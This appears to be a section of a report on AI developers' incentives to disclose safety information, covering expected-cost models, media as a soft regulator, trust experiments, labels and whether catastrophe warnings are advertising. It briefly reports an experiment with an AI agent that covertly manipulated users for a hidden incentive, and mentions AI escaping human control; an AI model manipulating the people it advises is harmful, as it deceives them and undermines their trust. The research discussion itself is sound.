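As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety test costs a developer $20 million, being exposed for skipping it would cost $150 million, and the chance of exposure is 10 percent. Skipping the test has an expected cost of $15 million, so the developer skips it. If several newspapers then assign reporters to cover AI safety and the chance of exposure rises to 30 percent, the expected cost becomes $45 million, and the developer pays for the test even though nobody at the company has become more ethical.

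However, the developer could also respond to the reporters by keeping its secrets better. If strict contracts with employees cost $1 million and cut the chance of exposure from 30 to 5 percent, secrecy has an expected cost of $8.5 million, which is less than the cost of testing. A 2024 investigation by the news site Vox found similar restrictions at OpenAI, whose contracts stopped departing employees from criticizing it. The company removed the clauses after the story appeared. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes it harder for companies to keep employees quiet through contracts.

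The formula also leaves out most of the harm. An accident might cost the public $10 billion, but the developer considers only its own loss of $150 million.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) models the same incentive more fully. A developer gains $b$ each time someone adopts its product, and making the product safe costs the developer an extra $c$. Users gain from safe products and lose from unsafe ones. Some users always adopt, some never do, and some follow free news that is right half the time. The rest pay for careful reporting, which correctly identifies a developer as safe or unsafe with probability $q$.

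Only the readers of careful reporting treat safe and unsafe developers differently. They adopt a safe product with probability $q$ and an unsafe one with probability $1-q$. If they make up a share $x$ of users, the payoffs in the model imply that safety is profitable when

$$c < x(2q-1)b$$

With $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0.1$, safety is profitable only if at least 31 percent of users follow reporting that is right 90 percent of the time. If the reporting is right only 70 percent of the time, at least 63 percent must follow it. Inaccurate reporting can therefore make safety unprofitable even if many people read it.

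Good journalism can also reduce demand for itself, because users have little reason to pay for reporting once most products are safe. At the prices in one of the paper's examples, this happens when about 88 percent of developers are safe. Users then adopt everything, unsafe developers move in to exploit them, and careful reporting becomes worth buying again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found such cycles in their simulations, but from 38.6 percent of the starting points they tried, the population ended up with only unsafe products and no one willing to use them.

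*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) used an earlier model and found that factual reporting could make strict regulation unnecessary. That seems too optimistic for the dangers people fear most. In the later model, an unsafe product hurts only the person who uses it, so careful users can protect themselves, but being careful wouldn't protect them from an AI system that escaped human control. Companies may also lose less from exposure than these models assume, because many people keep using products from companies they distrust.

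### When honesty lowers trust

Transparency can reduce trust. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than people who didn't. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using AI 20 percent less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann (2025) attribute this to a perceived lack of legitimacy, because people expect a human to do such work and see the use of AI as improper. The effect was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear.

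The distrust that can follow disclosure of AI use is not a reason for developers to keep quiet about safety. A student who learns that software graded her essay finds out that her professor did less work than she expected, whereas someone who reads a system card already knows that the company makes AI and may find out that it did more testing than he expected. People also seem to lose trust because AI was used, not because someone was honest about using it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, told 3,600 Americans and Britons whether a human or a chatbot would contact them for a political campaign. Participants thought worse of the organization when it used a chatbot, although both versions were equally open.

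Even the evidence on disclosing AI use is narrower than 13 experiments might suggest. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews several disclosure experiments, all with American, Dutch or British participants, and notes that the effect in advertising was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 news readers, a detailed note about the use of AI lowered trust but a single line didn't. The readers also checked sources more often after either kind of note, which would be a good result for a safety report.

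One result in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) probably does apply to developers. People lost the most trust when somebody else revealed their use of AI. If this holds for safety failures, a developer should sometimes admit them, even if it feels no duty to the public. For example, if admitting a failure would cost it $30 million and being found out would cost $150 million, it should admit the failure when the chance of being found out is above 20 percent.

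### Testing labels and incident reports

Most people will never read a safety framework. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) points out that audit documents are mainly for regulators and experts, and suggests using labels to tell everyone else the audit results. Researchers have tested such labels several times, with mixed findings.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an automated adviser. Some learned that a reliable agency had certified the adviser, some that mathematical methods had proved it would respect their preferences, and some got no assurance. The assurances had almost no effect on trust. The investment's later success or failure had a much larger effect. If this is typical, a developer's record will matter more to the public than its certificates, but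 a record is not much help in judging the risk of a disaster that can happen only once.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) found in three studies that a simple certification label increased people's trust in AI systems and their intention to use them. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with trustworthiness labels styled like traffic lights. People trusted products with better labels more and thought they were worth more money, but the labels didn't change their opinion of the brand. A safety label might therefore help a company sell a product without improving the company's reputation.

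Pfeuffer also found that people rated unlabeled products about the same as those with a middling label. If people assume that a silent company is average, a company with below-average safety does better by staying silent, which challenges the theory that once good companies disclose, the rest have to follow. But in *Beyond Black Boxes*, seeing labeled systems made people trust unlabeled ones less, so the pressure to disclose could grow once labels become common.

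The source of the label probably matters too. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party. No participants in these studies judged a frontier model or a real audit of its developer, and a fridge that leaks personal data poses a very different risk from a model that might help someone make a weapon.

The closest experiment to a test of incident reports is *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). Participants got advice from an AI agent with a hidden incentive, and an interface showed some of them the agent's manipulative tactics. Those participants rated the agent as much less ethical (by 0.85 standard deviations) but were only somewhat less willing to rely on its advice (by 0.52). At the end, the researchers told everyone the truth, and trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups.

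A developer that reports an incident may therefore hurt its competitors as well as itself, as happened with the recalled Swiss cheese. But both groups had dealt with a manipulative agent, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to the disclosure. It also didn't include a company that confessed. A better test would describe the same incident to everyone, telling a random third that the developer had reported it, another third that a journalist had uncovered it, and the rest nothing about how it came out. Participants would then rate their trust in the developer and its rivals.

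### Candor or advertising?

AI companies are unusual in warning that their product could end human civilization. Some people see these warnings as honest because they work against the companies' interests by frightening customers, helping critics and making strict laws more likely. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a statement, now with more than 1,000 signatories, criticizing the risks the company was taking. A developer that called its models harmless might have attracted less attention.

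Others think the warnings are a form of advertising. A company that says its AI agents might be able to take over the internet is also claiming they are extremely capable. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on November 19, in the largest initial public offering ever, after telling investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks. The warning clearly didn't deter enough investors to prevent a record offering. But they might have paid even more without it, and companies have legal reasons to put warnings in a prospectus, so the sale is little evidence of why Anthropic included one.

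Critics also accuse large developers of talking about danger to get rules that small ones can't afford. A $5 million audit would equal about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but a tenth of the annual revenue of a startup that earns $50 million a year. Many of the Americans who told Verasight that the industry's proposals mainly served the companies may have had this in mind, since the answer they chose mentioned shaping regulations. But California's law is a poor example, because Anthropic endorsed it even though it mostly spares the startups that Anthropic would supposedly want to hold back.

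Both explanations can be true of the same company, or even the same executive. A warning can also be true when the motive for it is selfish.

The most useful evidence about a company's motives is an action that an insincere company wouldn't take. Speeches are weak evidence because a company gives up almost nothing by making them. The November pause is stronger evidence, since Anthropic presumably loses sales while it lasts. How much stronger depends partly on whether Anthropic had a model ready to release, whether selected customers can still buy access, and whether the pause continues if a competitor moves ahead. The pause also began 11 days after the share sale, when a drop in expected revenue could no longer reduce the amount Anthropic raised.

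Lobbying records would also help show whether a company's warnings are sincere. A company that fears its product should support rules that restrict it more than its smaller rivals, and should keep supporting them when they might pass. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a different mismatch at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' reassuring public statements didn't fit their companies' conduct or positions on legislation. Internal forecasts would be even better evidence, because public warnings of catastrophe would look like marketing if managers privately put the chance of it near zero.

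Researchers could test the advertising theory without access to company secrets by showing a random half of a group of corporate software buyers a developer's warning about its model, then asking both halves how capable the model is and how much they would pay for it. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe, but participants didn't say whether they would buy it. If the warning raised the price buyers would pay, developers would have a commercial reason to give it whether or not they believed it.
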